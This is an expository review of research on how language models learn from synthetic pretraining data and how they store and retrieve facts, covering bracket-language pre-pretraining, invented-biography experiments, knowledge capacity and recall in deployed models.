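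Later studies gave mixed results. Mita and colleagues (2026), in *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models*, designed a bracket language with grammatical agreement and movement. In one run, a model pre-pretrained on it reached a given loss with 35% fewer steps, counting the pre-pretraining steps. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) tested pre-pretraining on bracket languages before training on English and five other European languages, and found that it does not always help.

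### Larger models and longer training

*Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on models with 500 million to 7 billion parameters and up to 100 billion tokens of ordinary training data. It used four data mixtures, three of which included code and mathematics. Most results come from a single run.

The benefits of pre-pretraining on k-Shuffle Dyck lasted, with the average score on ten general benchmarks rising by at least 0.6 points in nine of the 12 combinations of three model sizes and four data mixtures. A pre-pretrained model with 3 billion parameters, trained on a mixture of mostly web text called Marin, scored 62.3 after 63 billion tokens. The same model without pre-pretraining scored 62.0 after 84 billion, so the extra phase saved at least 21 billion tokens. At 7 billion parameters, the average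 gain was smaller, at 0.6 points.

Gains on grammar were much less consistent. Yamaguchi and colleagues called a gain stable if its average was larger than its standard deviation across checkpoints. BLiMP scores rose in nine of the 12 combinations, but only one of these gains was stable. They also measured how well models repeat a list of nouns that appeared earlier in the text. Performance on this test of long-range retrieval improved in all 12 combinations, and seven of the gains were stable.

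They then compared four types of pre-pretraining at 3 billion parameters. MP-Struct is a version of Mita and colleagues' language. The cellular automaton task uses successive states of a grid in which each cell changes according to its neighbours. In the last task, the model removes repeated items from a list. The table shows changes relative to no pre-pretraining, averaged over the four mixtures. For retrieval loss, lower is better.

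| Task | Ten benchmarks | BLiMP | Retrieval loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Shuffle Dyck | +1.3 | +0.5 | −0.063 |
| MP-Struct | +0.9 | +0.6 | −0.044 |
| Cellular automaton | +1.2 | +1.3 | −0.082 |
| Removing repeats | −7.2 | −2.3 | +0.587 |

The cellular automaton has no grammar, yet it helped about as much as the bracket languages. This is strong evidence that the gains don't depend on grammatical structure. Yamaguchi and colleagues attribute them to long-range retrieval. They argue that the three helpful tasks require a model to find a specific earlier token, while removing repeats only requires a running record of what has appeared.

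The evidence that retrieval explains the gain is weaker than the evidence that grammar doesn't. In the table, BLiMP and retrieval scores improve or worsen together, so the comparison cannot separate them. BLiMP was also noisy in the longer runs, with differences from +3.1 to −15.5 points, which could hide a small real gain. And a model can predict k-Shuffle Dyck by keeping a count for each bracket type, without finding a specific bracket. A direct test would disrupt retrieval inside a trained model and check whether the gain disappears.

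### Equal text and equal compute

In *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) asked whether the computation used to train on artificial text would help more if used on natural text. In their main experiments, they trained every model with the same total computation. For some models, they used 1% to 10% of it on k-Shuffle Dyck, cellular automata or other data, and the rest on natural text.

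Pre-pretraining never significantly lowered loss on natural text, even when the models had only 100 million tokens of it. In that setting, repeated passes over the same text worked better than any artificial data. A model with 881 million parameters and a budget of 50 billion tokens, 0.5 billion of which went to brackets or automata, showed no significant reduction in loss and no improvement in its average score on 22 benchmarks. A few benchmark scores rose in the smallest experiments, but in some of these cases an extra phase of web text did about as well.

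Stern and colleagues also tested adding pre-pretraining to a fixed amount of natural text. It helped models trained on 50 million or 100 million tokens of that text. With 1 billion tokens, the benefit disappeared if the models started from well-chosen random parameters.

The benefit of pre-pretraining can depend on the model's starting parameters. Stern and colleagues first reproduced an earlier result in which pre-pretraining on cellular automata improved perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 5.4%. They then reduced the spread of the initial token vectors. This improved the model without pre-pretraining by 9.0% and eliminated the difference between it and the pre-pretrained model.

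The two studies mostly made different comparisons. Yamaguchi and colleagues kept the amount of natural text equal and gave some models extra training on artificial data. Stern and colleagues kept computation equal in their main experiments, so every step on artificial data replaced training on natural text. Pre-pretraining can therefore help someone who has run out of natural text, but still be a poor choice for someone who could use the same computation to train on more of it.

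This difference in accounting does not fully reconcile the results. In Yamaguchi and colleagues' longest runs, pre-pretraining used only about 1% as much computation as the main training. Saving 21 billion tokens easily offsets that, so their 3-billion-parameter model would also have done better at equal computation.

Other differences between the studies may explain the rest. Yamaguchi and colleagues measured benchmark scores, while Stern and colleagues mainly measured loss, and one can improve without the other. Yamaguchi and colleagues also used larger models and did not vary the starting parameters. They compared brackets with an extra phase of natural text, and brackets usually gave better results. But they reset the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, between the two phases, and Stern and colleagues found that such a reset made the natural-text comparison perform worse.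 Both sets of measurements can be correct, but the saving of 21 billion tokens may be smaller against a better-tuned baseline.

Stern and colleagues also found that models started to lose their ability to predict brackets and automata as soon as training on natural text began. Mixing in artificial data throughout training prevented this loss but did not significantly improve predictions of natural text. These results make it less likely that the models kept a specific skill with nested structure and applied it to English, though they could have kept something more general.

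### Artificial text closer to English

Some researchers try to make artificial text more like English by fitting the generator to real text. Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Tree?*, developed tree-grams, which predict a token from the n − 1 tokens before it. An ordinary n-gram model relies on counts of token sequences, which become too sparse as n grows. A tree-gram instead merges the vectors of neighbouring tokens, level by level:

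h = W(z₁ ⊙ z₂)

Here z₁ and z₂ are neighbouring vectors, ⊙ multiplies their matching entries, and W is a matrix learned from the text. The model passes information up the tree and then back down to predict the next token, much like the inside and outside passes in Parley's account. Changing n controls how much preceding text the model can use, and changing the length of the vectors controls how much it can represent.

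Das and colleagues mainly used TinyStories, a synthetic collection of simple English stories. For contexts of up to 32 tokens, several kinds of neural language model reached almost the same loss. This suggests that their loss was close to the lowest possible, so it can roughly substitute for the known probabilities of an artificial grammar. Tree-grams matched this loss up to about n = 8, far better than other n-gram methods, but did worse than deep transformers on longer contexts.

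A trained tree-gram can generate new text for which researchers know the exact probability of every next token. It does not give a correct parse in the linguist's sense, because its internal vectors have no labels such as "noun phrase". Its merges also may not follow the boundaries of English phrases, even if the model fits the data well.

Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026), in *Learning to Learn a Language*, generated training data without using a grammar. Each sequence came from a new random program, in which a few dozen variables influence one another and produce one byte at a time. Some variables change more slowly than others, which creates long-range dependencies. The generated data could match natural text in byte frequencies, compressibility and the strength of dependencies between bytes up to 512 positions apart.

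Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich trained a transformer with 300 million parameters on these sequences alone, then gave it Wikipedia text in six languages without any further training. As it read, its loss fell from 8 bits per byte, equivalent to random guessing, to between 0.9 and 2.4 after a million bytes. Natural text influenced the design, because they chose the generator's settings according to how well models trained on its output predicted real languages. But the generator contains no phrases, so neither its statistical resemblance to English nor its success in preparing a model for English is evidence that it shares English grammar.

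## Invented biographies: storing a fact and being able to retrieve it

A learner can infer the rules of a grammar from examples, but most facts about people can't be inferred this way. Reading where a million people were born is no help in working out where the next person was born. In Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li studied how models learn such facts by training them on biographies of invented people and then asking questions about those people. Some models could recite the biographies almost perfectly but answer hardly any of the questions.

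### The bioS and bioR data

The main dataset, bioS, describes 100,000 people. A program gave each person a unique name and six attributes. It chose five of these, including the employer, independently at random, and the employer determines the sixth.

| Attribute | Options | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 200 years × 12 months × 28 days = 67,200 | 16.0 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.6 |
| University | 300 | 8.2 |
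| Major | 100 | 6.6 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.0 |
| Employer's city | Depends on the employer | 0 |

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking out one of 67,200 birth dates takes log₂ 67,200 ≈ 16 bits. The other attributes and one bit for a random pronoun bring the total to about 47.6 bits per person, not counting the name.

A biography has six sentences, one for each attribute, and the program wrote each sentence from one of about 50 templates. One template for the birth city gives "She spent her early years in Princeton, NJ." In the basic version, each person has a single biography, the sentences follow the order of the table, and the full name appears only in the first sentence.

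Allen-Zhu and Li varied the biographies by writing several for each person with different templates, shuffling the sentences, or repeating the full name in every sentence. For a second dataset, bioR, they had Meta's Llama model write more natural biographies, and it often added details of its own.

A person's birth city appears in the training text, so it is not latent in quite the same way as a nonterminal. But the training data doesn't include the table that produced the text, and when someone asks the model about a person, the answer is not in the prompt. Apart from the link between employers and their cities, no entry in the table helps to predict another, so a model can reliably give a person's university only if it has stored it from that person's biography.

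### Reciting without answering

Allen-Zhu and Li trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 with rotary position encoding on everyone's biographies. They then fine-tuned it (trained it further on a narrower task) with questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" They tested it on the same questions about the other half, whose biographies it had read but about whom it had never seen a question. An answer counted as correct only if it matched exactly.

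| Training text | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One biography each, fixed order | 9.7% |
| One biography each, shuffled | 4.4% |
| Five rewordings, fixed order | 41% |
| One wording in five shuffled orders | 70% |
| Five rewordings, shuffled | 96.6% |
| One biography each, fixed order, with questions mixed in from the start | 86.6% |

The model in the first row had memorised its training text. When it read a biography from the beginning, it predicted the attributes with more than 99% accuracy. When it was asked questions, it got birth dates right 33% of the time but averaged only about 5% on the other five attributes. For comparison, always answering "New York" for the employer's city would have been right 13.7% of the time.

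More training did not solve the problem. A model with 682 million parameters also failed after 1,350 passes through the biographies. Forgetting during fine-tuning does not explain the failure either. Allen-Zhu and Li mostly used LoRA, a method that freezes the original parameters and trains small additions to them, and accuracy improved only slightly. When they fine-tuned all the parameters, the model answered nearly every question about the people in the fine-tuning data but still failed on questions about other people.

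Allen-Zhu and Li call the missing ability knowledge extraction, which means answering a question about a fact that appeared in the training data only in another form. A model can store a fact without being able to extract it, and testing whether the model can complete its training sentences measures only storage.

The last row of the table shows that a single fixed biography can be enough if the model is trained on questions while it is still learning the facts. In that experiment, questions about half of the people made up 80% of the training tokens. The model first learned the answers for those people from the questions, then learned to predict their biographies. Later it learned the other people's biographies and began to answer questions about them. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to a student who studies to pass the test. On bioR, the same method reached 77.7%.

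### Where the model stores a fact

To predict the employer in a fixed-order biography, a model can use everything that comes before it, including the birth date, birth city, university and major. Birth date and city have 13.4 million possible combinations, so among 100,000 people they nearly always identify one person, just as the name does. The model could therefore learn that someone born in Princeton on October 2, 1996 works for Meta, without linking Meta to the name. It could then complete the biography without being able to answer a question that gives only the name.

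Allen-Zhu and Li tested this explanation with two types of probe. The first, which they call P-probing, reads the model's last layer at six positions in a biography, each just before an attribute appears. At every position, a linear classifier predicts all six attributes. In the fixed-order model, accuracy for the employer was at most 2.4% until the position just before the employer's name, where it jumped to 99.5%. Always guessing the most common answer gives 1.5% accuracy. In the model trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies, accuracy was already 99.9% at the first position, before any attribute had appeared.

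A version of bioS with partly fixed orders supports the same explanation. For example, the university always came before the major, but the pair could be anywhere in the biography. The probe predicted the major much better once the university had appeared, so the model had learned to rely partly on the university to recall the major.

The second type, Q-probing, gives the model only the person's name and uses a linear classifier to read an attribute from the last hidden state. Its accuracy closely tracked that of the fine-tuned models across the different versions of the data. Fine-tuning could teach the model to answer questions about an attribute when the classifier could read that attribute from the name.

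A capable probe might do some of the parsing itself when the task involves a grammar, but this is much less of a concern with the biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li trained their probes on half of the people. The program had paired names with employers at random, so a probe could not work out a new person's employer from the name alone. Allen-Zhu and Li also let the probes make small changes to the model's embedding layer, but these could not supply facts about new people either. Whatever a probe reads about a new person must therefore come from what the model stored.

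Q-probing did not recover most attributes from the fixed-order model, even though that model could recite them all in context. A failed probe therefore shows only that a fact is unavailable in the form and place the probe tests, and the model may still have stored it.

Allen-Zhu and Li infer that extraction depends on what the model stores at the name because their probe results match the model's behaviour. They did not test this by editing the model's hidden states. The match is convincing across so many datasets, but fine-tuning and probing are similar procedures. Both train a small addition to the model on half of the people and test it on the rest, so one would expect them to succeed and fail together.

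### Celebrities and masked words

In real text, some people have many biographies and others have one. To imitate this, Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities", each with five reworded and shuffled biographies, to a dataset in which everyone else had one shuffled biography. They fine-tuned the model on questions about the celebrities only. Its accuracy on the other people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their biographies had not changed. On the bioR dataset, accuracy rose from 10.0% to 76.3%.

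The celebrities' biographies contain no information about anyone else, so the model must have carried over a way of storing facts. Probes on the ordinary people confirmed that the model now linked more of their attributes directly to their names. The benefit was smaller when the two groups' biographies differed in format. Replacing the celebrities' biographies with Wikipedia articles and books improved the model's English but did not enable it to answer the questions.

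Allen-Zhu and Li also tested whether fixed order matters less to a model that can read in both directions. They changed their GPT-2 so that every token could attend to every other, and trained it to restore hidden words, as BERT does. Even with twice as many training steps, the model could answer questions only about birth dates and majors.

They explain this by how well neighbouring words predict each other. If the hidden word is "Bellevue", the "WA" beside it is a strong clue, so the model has little reason to link the city to the person. The month, day and year of a birth date are independent of one another, and many majors are single words, so the name is the best clue for these.

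### Answering questions that need one more step

Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models* starts from models that can extract nearly every fact, and asks whether they can do anything with it. Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned these models to judge whether a person was born in an even month, for example, or which of two people had the "luckier" major. They gave each of the 100 majors an arbitrary luckiness score from 0 to 99, which the model had to learn from the fine-tuning examples. Some models answered directly, while others could first write out the relevant facts, such as "October" or "Communications". The figures below are for fine-tuning on 50,000 people:

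| Task | Guessing | Direct answer | Answer after writing the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the birth month even? | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Is one birth month later than another? | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
| What is the major's score modulo 5? | 20.0% | 31.6% | 99.3% |
| Is one major luckier than another? | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |
| What is the difference between two majors' scores? | 1.0% | 1.1% | 98.4% |

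The last column shows that the models could learn the scores and compare them. They failed when they had to retrieve a fact and apply a further step to it without writing anything down. Even on the question about months, which only requires sorting 12 months into two groups, they needed 10,000 examples to reach 76% accuracy. In a larger experiment with 2.5 million examples, they still did barely better than guessing when comparing majors directly.

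Practice at writing out the facts didn't help the models when they later had to answer directly. Fine-tuning them first on simple questions about the facts also made little difference. This may be because a fact becomes available only in the late layers, leaving the model few layers in which to use it. Writing the fact down puts it in the input, where every layer can work on it. Allen-Zhu and Li did not test this explanation, and their evidence here is entirely behavioural.

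The models also had trouble starting in the middle of an attribute. Some could give a full birth date, such as "October 2, 1996", but not the year alone, because in training the year had always followed the month and day. Similarly, when the training text had always given the employer before its city, models could name the company and then the city, but often failed when asked for the city first.

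The models did even worse at searching in reverse, scoring close to zero when given all six attributes and asked for the person's first name. This held even when training included reworded and shuffled biographies, with questions mixed in from the start. Accuracy improved only when some attributes came before the name in the training biographies. Unlike a database, which can look up a row from any column, these models learned the table in one direction. Allen-Zhu and Li found similar weaknesses in GPT-4 at the time, though its training data wasn't known outside OpenAI.

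### How many facts fit in a model

The 100,000 people are too few to fill a model of this size. For Part 3.3 (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li created up to 20 million people and measured the number of bits stored per parameter:

R = [N log₂(N₀ / e^p₁) + N log₂(S₀ / e^p₂)] / P

N is the number of people and P the number of parameters. N₀ is the number of possible names, 400 × 400 × 1,000 = 160 million, and S₀ is the number of possible sets of attributes, about 2^47.6. The model's average loss is p₁ on a whole name and p₂ on a person's whole set of attributes. The formula is based on a proof that a model with these losses must hold at least about that much information, however it encodes the information.

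A perfect model has p₂ = 0, since it is never unsure of an attribute. Its loss on names is p₁ = ln N, because the best it can do is give each of the N names the same probability. Each person then contributes log₂(N₀ / N) + 47.6 bits. For the 100,000 people in Part 3.1, that is 58.2 bits each and 5.8 million bits in total. At two bits per parameter, a model with about 3 million parameters could store all of them. The models that failed to answer questions had at least 40 times as many parameters, so a lack of capacity did not cause the failure.

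Two bits per parameter is what Allen-Zhu and Li found when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, usually in different words. The best GPT-2 models reached this figure across sizes from 1 million to 500 million parameters, and none exceeded 2.3. When each fact appeared only 100 times, the best models stored about one bit per parameter. The figure also depends on other conditions:

| Change | Effect on capacity |
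|---|---|
| Rounding the trained parameters to 8 bits | Negligible |
| Rounding them to 4 bits | Falls to about 0.7 bits per parameter |
| Removing the feed-forward step from every layer | Little effect at 1,000 exposures, more than 1.5 times lower at 100 |
| Splitting the feed-forward step into 32 "experts", few of which process any given token | 1.3 times lower at 1,000 exposures |
| Making 7/8 of the text about people who hardly ever recur | Up to 20 times lower at 100 exposures |
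| The same, with a special token before each useful biography | 2 times lower at 100 exposures |

Transformers without the feed-forward step, the second of the two steps in each layer, stored almost as much knowledge as those with it when training was long enough, although researchers often describe that step as the place where facts are stored. Allen-Zhu and Li mention, without giving figures, that removing the last layer from a model near its storage capacity can destroy far more than that layer's share of the knowledge. A fact may therefore depend on parameters spread over many layers.

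Capacity in this sense measures how much a model stores, not how much can be extracted from it. Models trained on a single version of each biography also stored nearly two bits per parameter, although such facts are almost impossible to extract. For the varied biographies, Allen-Zhu and Li tested extraction separately by fine-tuning on half of the people. The models could answer questions about most of what they had stored. Total accuracy was lower, by a factor of about 1.2, only in models at the limit of their capacity.

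In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated a higher figure of about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained GPT-style models on sequences of random tokens and calculated how many bits the trained model saved in encoding those sequences. Random tokens have no pattern to learn, so any saving had to come from memorisation. Doubling the numerical precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

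The earlier figure may still be right, because the two experiments count different things. Morris and colleagues count every token, while Allen-Zhu and Li count only names and attributes. A model trained on biographies must also use parameters to store the wording, and must recall each fact in sentences it has never seen. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites both studies for a range of 2 to 4 bits, and reports that recall of real facts across 93 open-weight models rises with the logarithm of model size.

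Reasoning over facts appears to take far more parameters than storing them. *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning* (2025) estimates that a model can reliably reason over only about 0.008 bits of a knowledge graph (a network of linked facts) per parameter. That is 1/250 of Allen-Zhu and Li's figure for storage, though the two studies define bits differently.

Researchers have since used the biography test to compare model designs. In Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu used 100 exposures per fact, because differences between designs tend to disappear with longer training. Canon layers raised a transformer's capacity by 10% to 15%. When all the models had Canon layers, those that replace ordinary attention with a compressed running memory stored about 40% more than transformers. At 100 exposures, these results reflect how fast a design learns facts as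 well as how many it can hold.

### How facts appear during training

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, tracked models during training. They rewrote the biographies so that every sentence gave the person's full name and the type of attribute before the attribute. They could then measure knowledge from the loss on the attributes, without fine-tuning the model on questions at every checkpoint. The test sentences used templates that the model had not seen for that person, so reciting a memorised sentence would not help.

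They compared this loss with that of an ideal model that knows how common each attribute is but nothing about any individual. Their main model, with 44 million parameters outside its embeddings, learned in three stages:

1. It quickly learned the overall frequencies and reached the loss of the ideal model without individual knowledge.
2. It stayed there for a time that grew almost in proportion to the number of people.
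3. It began to link individuals to their attributes, and the loss fell again.

To find out what happened during the plateau, Zucchet and colleagues saved a model's attention patterns at various points in training. They then trained new models, using one saved set of patterns in place of each model's own throughout training. Models given patterns from after the plateau had no plateau. Patterns from the first thousand steps made learning slower than patterns from an untrained model did, apparently because they gave more weight to the words that indicate the type of attribute than to the person's name.

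This intervention supports the view that a model must learn to attend to names before it can store facts about them efficiently. However, it concerns the speed of learning and does not show which parts of the finished model produce a particular answer.

The plateau was shorter when some people appeared more often than others. The model then took longer to learn about the rarer people, so training worked best when it began with a small group and later covered everyone equally often. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that this partly explains the celebrity effect, since attention patterns learned from frequent people can also work for the rest. They expect the effect to have been larger in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, where the ordinary people had only one biography each.

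As soon as the models began to learn facts, they also began to give confident wrong answers about people who were not in the training data. A model that recognised a name as unfamiliar would instead predict each answer according to its overall frequency in the training data. The models were less confident about these people than about those in the training data, but still far too confident.

Fine-tuning on new people damaged the models' knowledge of the old ones. Most of the loss came within a few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new people. Mixing in old biographies helped restore this knowledge but did not prevent the initial drop. Attention patterns hardly changed during this period, and a small network with no attention showed the same behaviour. Zucchet and colleagues conclude that the new facts mainly corrupt associations in the feed-forward layers.

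### Biographies that contradict each other

Because the table's entries are independent, a researcher can also give one entry two values and see which one the model uses. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) did this in *Where Knowledge Collides* by further training four pretrained models of 1 to 4 billion parameters on biographies of 2,000 invented people, half of whom had two biographies with different universities or employers. The researchers also trained a "clean" copy of each model without the second biographies.

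Pham and colleagues first converted the hidden states at each layer into next-token probabilities, as if that layer were the last. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the two copies' predictions became more certain at the same rate until about layer 40. After that, the clean copy's predictions converged on one answer while the other copy's became less certain. The other models showed a similar pattern. These results show only where the competing answers become readable.

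They then intervened on the attention heads. For each person, they identified the 30 heads that contributed most to each of the two answers, and kept only those that supported one answer and not the other. Setting the heads behind the model's current answer to zero often flipped it. Pham and colleagues repeated the test with conflicting statements about real subjects:

| Model | Answers flipped, invented people | Answers flipped, real subjects |
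|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 66.9% | 41.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 84.0% | 40.9% |
| OPT-2.7B | 99.4% | 51.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 81.7% | 20.3% |

On average, this meant removing only 7 to 14 heads for an invented person. The result is good evidence that the models use these heads to produce the answer, but it is less surprising than the percentages suggest, because Pham and colleagues chose the heads for their direct contribution to that answer. It also does not show where the fact is stored. The heads may only pass on what earlier layers have retrieved, and Pham and colleagues did not intervene on the feed-forward layers, which Zucchet and colleagues' results point to.

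The important heads differed from person to person. Pham and colleagues selected only the heads that ranked highly for at least half of the people and replaced those heads' outputs with the ones from the clean copy. This flipped between 5% and 52% of answers about invented people. The team found no sign of a general mechanism for settling conflicts, and suggests that each fact has its own route to the output and that the stronger signal determines the answer.

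The results may be weaker for real subjects because those subjects had already appeared in many contexts during the models' original training. Fewer heads supported only one of the two answers for these subjects. An invented person has only the associations that the researchers supplied, which makes the competing facts easier to separate.

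## Whether the biography findings hold for real facts

Allen-Zhu and Li's biography experiments lead to three predictions about models trained on natural text. These models should store some facts that they can't recall when asked. They should answer better when the training text words a fact in several ways, which raised accuracy from 9.7% to 96.6% in the biography experiments. They should also struggle with questions that reverse the order in which the training text presents a fact. Tests on real documents provide some support for all three predictions, but the effects are smaller and their causes are harder to separate.

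### Facts that models can complete but not recall

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models from OpenAI and Google on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Each fact links two entities, such as the band Love and Money and its bassist, Bobby Paterson. The entity that comes first in the article is the subject, and the other is the object. A direct question asks for the object (who was the bassist?), and a reverse question asks for the subject (which band did Paterson help form?).

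They defined two properties by how a model behaves:

- A model *encodes* a fact if it can supply the object after reading the article up to that point. It can do this by completing the sentence or by answering a question added to the text.
- A model *knows* a fact if it can answer four questions without the article. Two are direct and two are reverse, each in a different wording.

Each model answered every question eight times. With c correct and i incorrect answers, the grade for a question q is:

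g(q) = c / (c + i)

A fact counts as encoded if g(q) is above 0.5 on at least one of the two encoding tasks, and as known if g(q) is above 0.5 on all four questions. Models answered the four questions both with and without "thinking", which is text a model writes before its answer. Thinking was not allowed on the encoding tasks, where it could have let a model work out a fact it had not stored.

The table shows results for seven of the models, as percentages of all facts:

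| Model | Encoded | Recalled directly | Recalled only with thinking | Encoded but not recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma3-27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 |
| Gemma3-1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

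Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 encoded nearly every fact, but without thinking they failed to recall 26% and 34% of the facts, respectively. With thinking, they still failed to recall 11% and 12%. Larger Gemma3 models encoded far more facts than smaller ones, but they also had a larger share of facts that they encoded and could not recall.

The encoding tasks resemble reciting a biography, and the four questions resemble the questions about invented people. The biography experiments therefore predict the gap between the two, though it is much narrower than in models trained on a single fixed biography per person. But Calderon and colleagues judged whether a fact was encoded only from the model's behaviour, and used nothing like Allen-Zhu and Li's name probe. The article text, typically about 100 words, may also help a model infer an object it never stored, although the researchers tried to screen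 out guessable facts.

The definitions also widen the gap, because a model counts as encoding a fact if it passes either of two tasks, but counts as knowing it only if it passes all four questions. Some inconsistency between questions would be enough to make a model appear to encode more than it knows. The direct questions are the closest equivalent to the biography test, and on those alone GPT-5 knew 82.9% of the facts it encoded. It could not reliably answer direct questions about the rest, roughly one encoded fact in six.

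Popularity had a much larger effect on recall than on encoding. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5% of the less popular facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. It directly recalled 63.3% of the less popular facts it had encoded, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. This fits the biography account, since popular facts probably appear in more documents and more wordings, but nobody outside the companies that train these models can check the training data.

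In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the models had encoded but did not know directly, and less than 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps a model find what it has stored. Thinking also made correct answers more consistent in these models, so it does not seem to help merely by making answers more varied and giving a model more chances to be right. It may help because writing down related details recreates some of the context in which the model learned the fact, but the experiments did not test this.

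### Reversed questions

The biography models almost never produced a person's name when given the person's attributes. Deployed models do far better: GPT-5 correctly answered reverse questions about 74% of its encoded facts, compared with 82.9% for direct questions. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions. The encoding tasks require the model to produce the object, so counting only encoded facts could favour direct questions, but the gap remained when Calderon and colleagues included all the facts.

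Deployed models may do better because natural text often gives a fact in both orders. One article may introduce a band and then its bassist, while another starts with the bassist. Mixed order also helped the biography models.

Calderon and colleagues argue that models do link the two entities in both directions but fail to recall the link. Their evidence is that reverse questions were no harder than direct ones when the models could choose from four answers. But a model can answer a multiple-choice reverse question by working forwards. If the options are four bands, it can check who played bass in each and pick the one whose bassist was Paterson. Thinking, which reduced GPT-5's gap from 9 points to 2, could work the same way if the model lists candidates and checks them. These results are therefore compatible with facts being stored in only one direction.

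### Frequency in natural training text

To study how training text affects recall, researchers need to know which passages mention a given fact. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) identified these passages in English Wikipedia. They used hyperlinks, software that matches names to entities, and software that resolves phrases such as "the team". The software can distinguish, for instance, between "Buffalo" the city and "Buffalo" the football team. They then trained 12 models with 170 million to 1 billion parameters on the same text, without the annotations.

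The number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer predicted accuracy better than Wikipedia page views or the number of passages that mention either one alone. The models reached 66% accuracy on questions whose subject and answer often appeared together, but only 7.4% overall, because most of the questions were about rare facts. Larger models did better on facts with at least 100 passages mentioning both subject and answer, but hardly any better on rarer facts.

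How often a fact appeared in training only partly determined whether a model learned it. Gottesman and colleagues tested a 1-billion-parameter model every 20,000 training steps and found that it both learned and forgot more of the frequent facts than of the rare ones. It forgot some facts whose entities had appeared together more than 1,000 times between two tests, and learned others whose entities had appeared together ten times or fewer.

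For frequent facts, the model also tended to answer correctly when more of the passages named both entities explicitly, instead of using phrases such as "he" or "the 47th president". This could be because models attach facts to names, or because passages with explicit names state facts more clearly. Gottesman and colleagues suggest testing the cause by replacing pronouns with names in the training text, but they did not run this test.

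Counting passages is also an imperfect way to count how often a fact is stated, because a passage can mention France and Paris without stating that Paris is the capital. People rarely repeat one another word for word, so a fact that appears in 1,000 passages usually appears in many wordings. Frequency and variety of wording therefore rise together, and these results cannot separate their effects.

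### Training on rewritten documents

Researchers can control variety better by rewriting a fixed set of documents. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) used 265 articles and short books totaling 1.3 million tokens. They further trained Meta's Llama 3 8B on various versions of these texts, then tested it on four-choice questions without letting it see the documents. Training on the originals made the model worse at the questions.

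In EntiGraph, GPT-4 first lists the people, places and concepts in a document, then writes about how pairs and triples of them are related. Training on 455 million tokens of this text raised accuracy from 39.5% to 56.2%. Adding more ordinary paraphrases raised it much less. The original model scored 60.4% when a search system put relevant passages in its prompt.

The advantage over paraphrases suggests that EntiGraph does more than vary the wording. If a document links A to B and B to C, the new text can state the link between A and C, which a model trained on the original might never infer. Yang and colleagues model this as a network of entities in which each new text covers a random pair and states the links on a path between them, if one exists. After t texts, the share of pairs that the model knows is roughly:

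Acc(t) ≈ p + C(1 − Σₖ μ(k)(1 − aₖ)ᵗ)

p is the share of pairs that the documents link directly, and C sets how much more can be deduced from them. Pairs are divided into types because some are easier to cover than others. μ(k) is the proportion of pairs of type k, and aₖ is the chance that a new text covers such a pair. Accuracy levels off once the new texts contain everything that can be deduced. A curve of this shape fits the measured results closely.

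The biographies already stated every fact outright, so rewording them could not help in this way. This makes EntiGraph's success weaker evidence for the effect of wording than it first appears. GPT-4 may also have added its own knowledge, since it answered 51.3% of the questions without seeing the documents.

In the biography experiments, practice questions about some people also helped models answer questions about others. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Mixed Training*, tried a similar approach on the same articles and books. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on equal amounts of rewritten documents and questions with explained answers. When trained on either type of text alone, the model stopped improving before it matched one that could search the documents. The mixture brought it to 67.0%, a relative improvement of 2.6% over search.

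Han and colleagues also combined the rewritten documents with questions about unrelated medical texts. This worked better than the rewritten documents alone, so some of the benefit carried over between subjects, though questions about the documents themselves worked best. The medical questions added training and gave the model practice at explaining an answer, which the test also required, so their benefit may be unrelated to how the model stored the documents' facts.

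### Separating varied wording from repetition

The fairest test of wording keeps the number of exposures the same. The Kimi Team (2025), in *Kimi K2*, reports such a test on an early version of the Chinese model Kimi K2. The team trained it on Wikipedia text in three ways and measured its accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| Training text | Passes through the text | Accuracy |
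|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 23.76% |
| One rewritten version | 10 | 27.39% |
| Ten rewritten versions | 1 | 28.94% |

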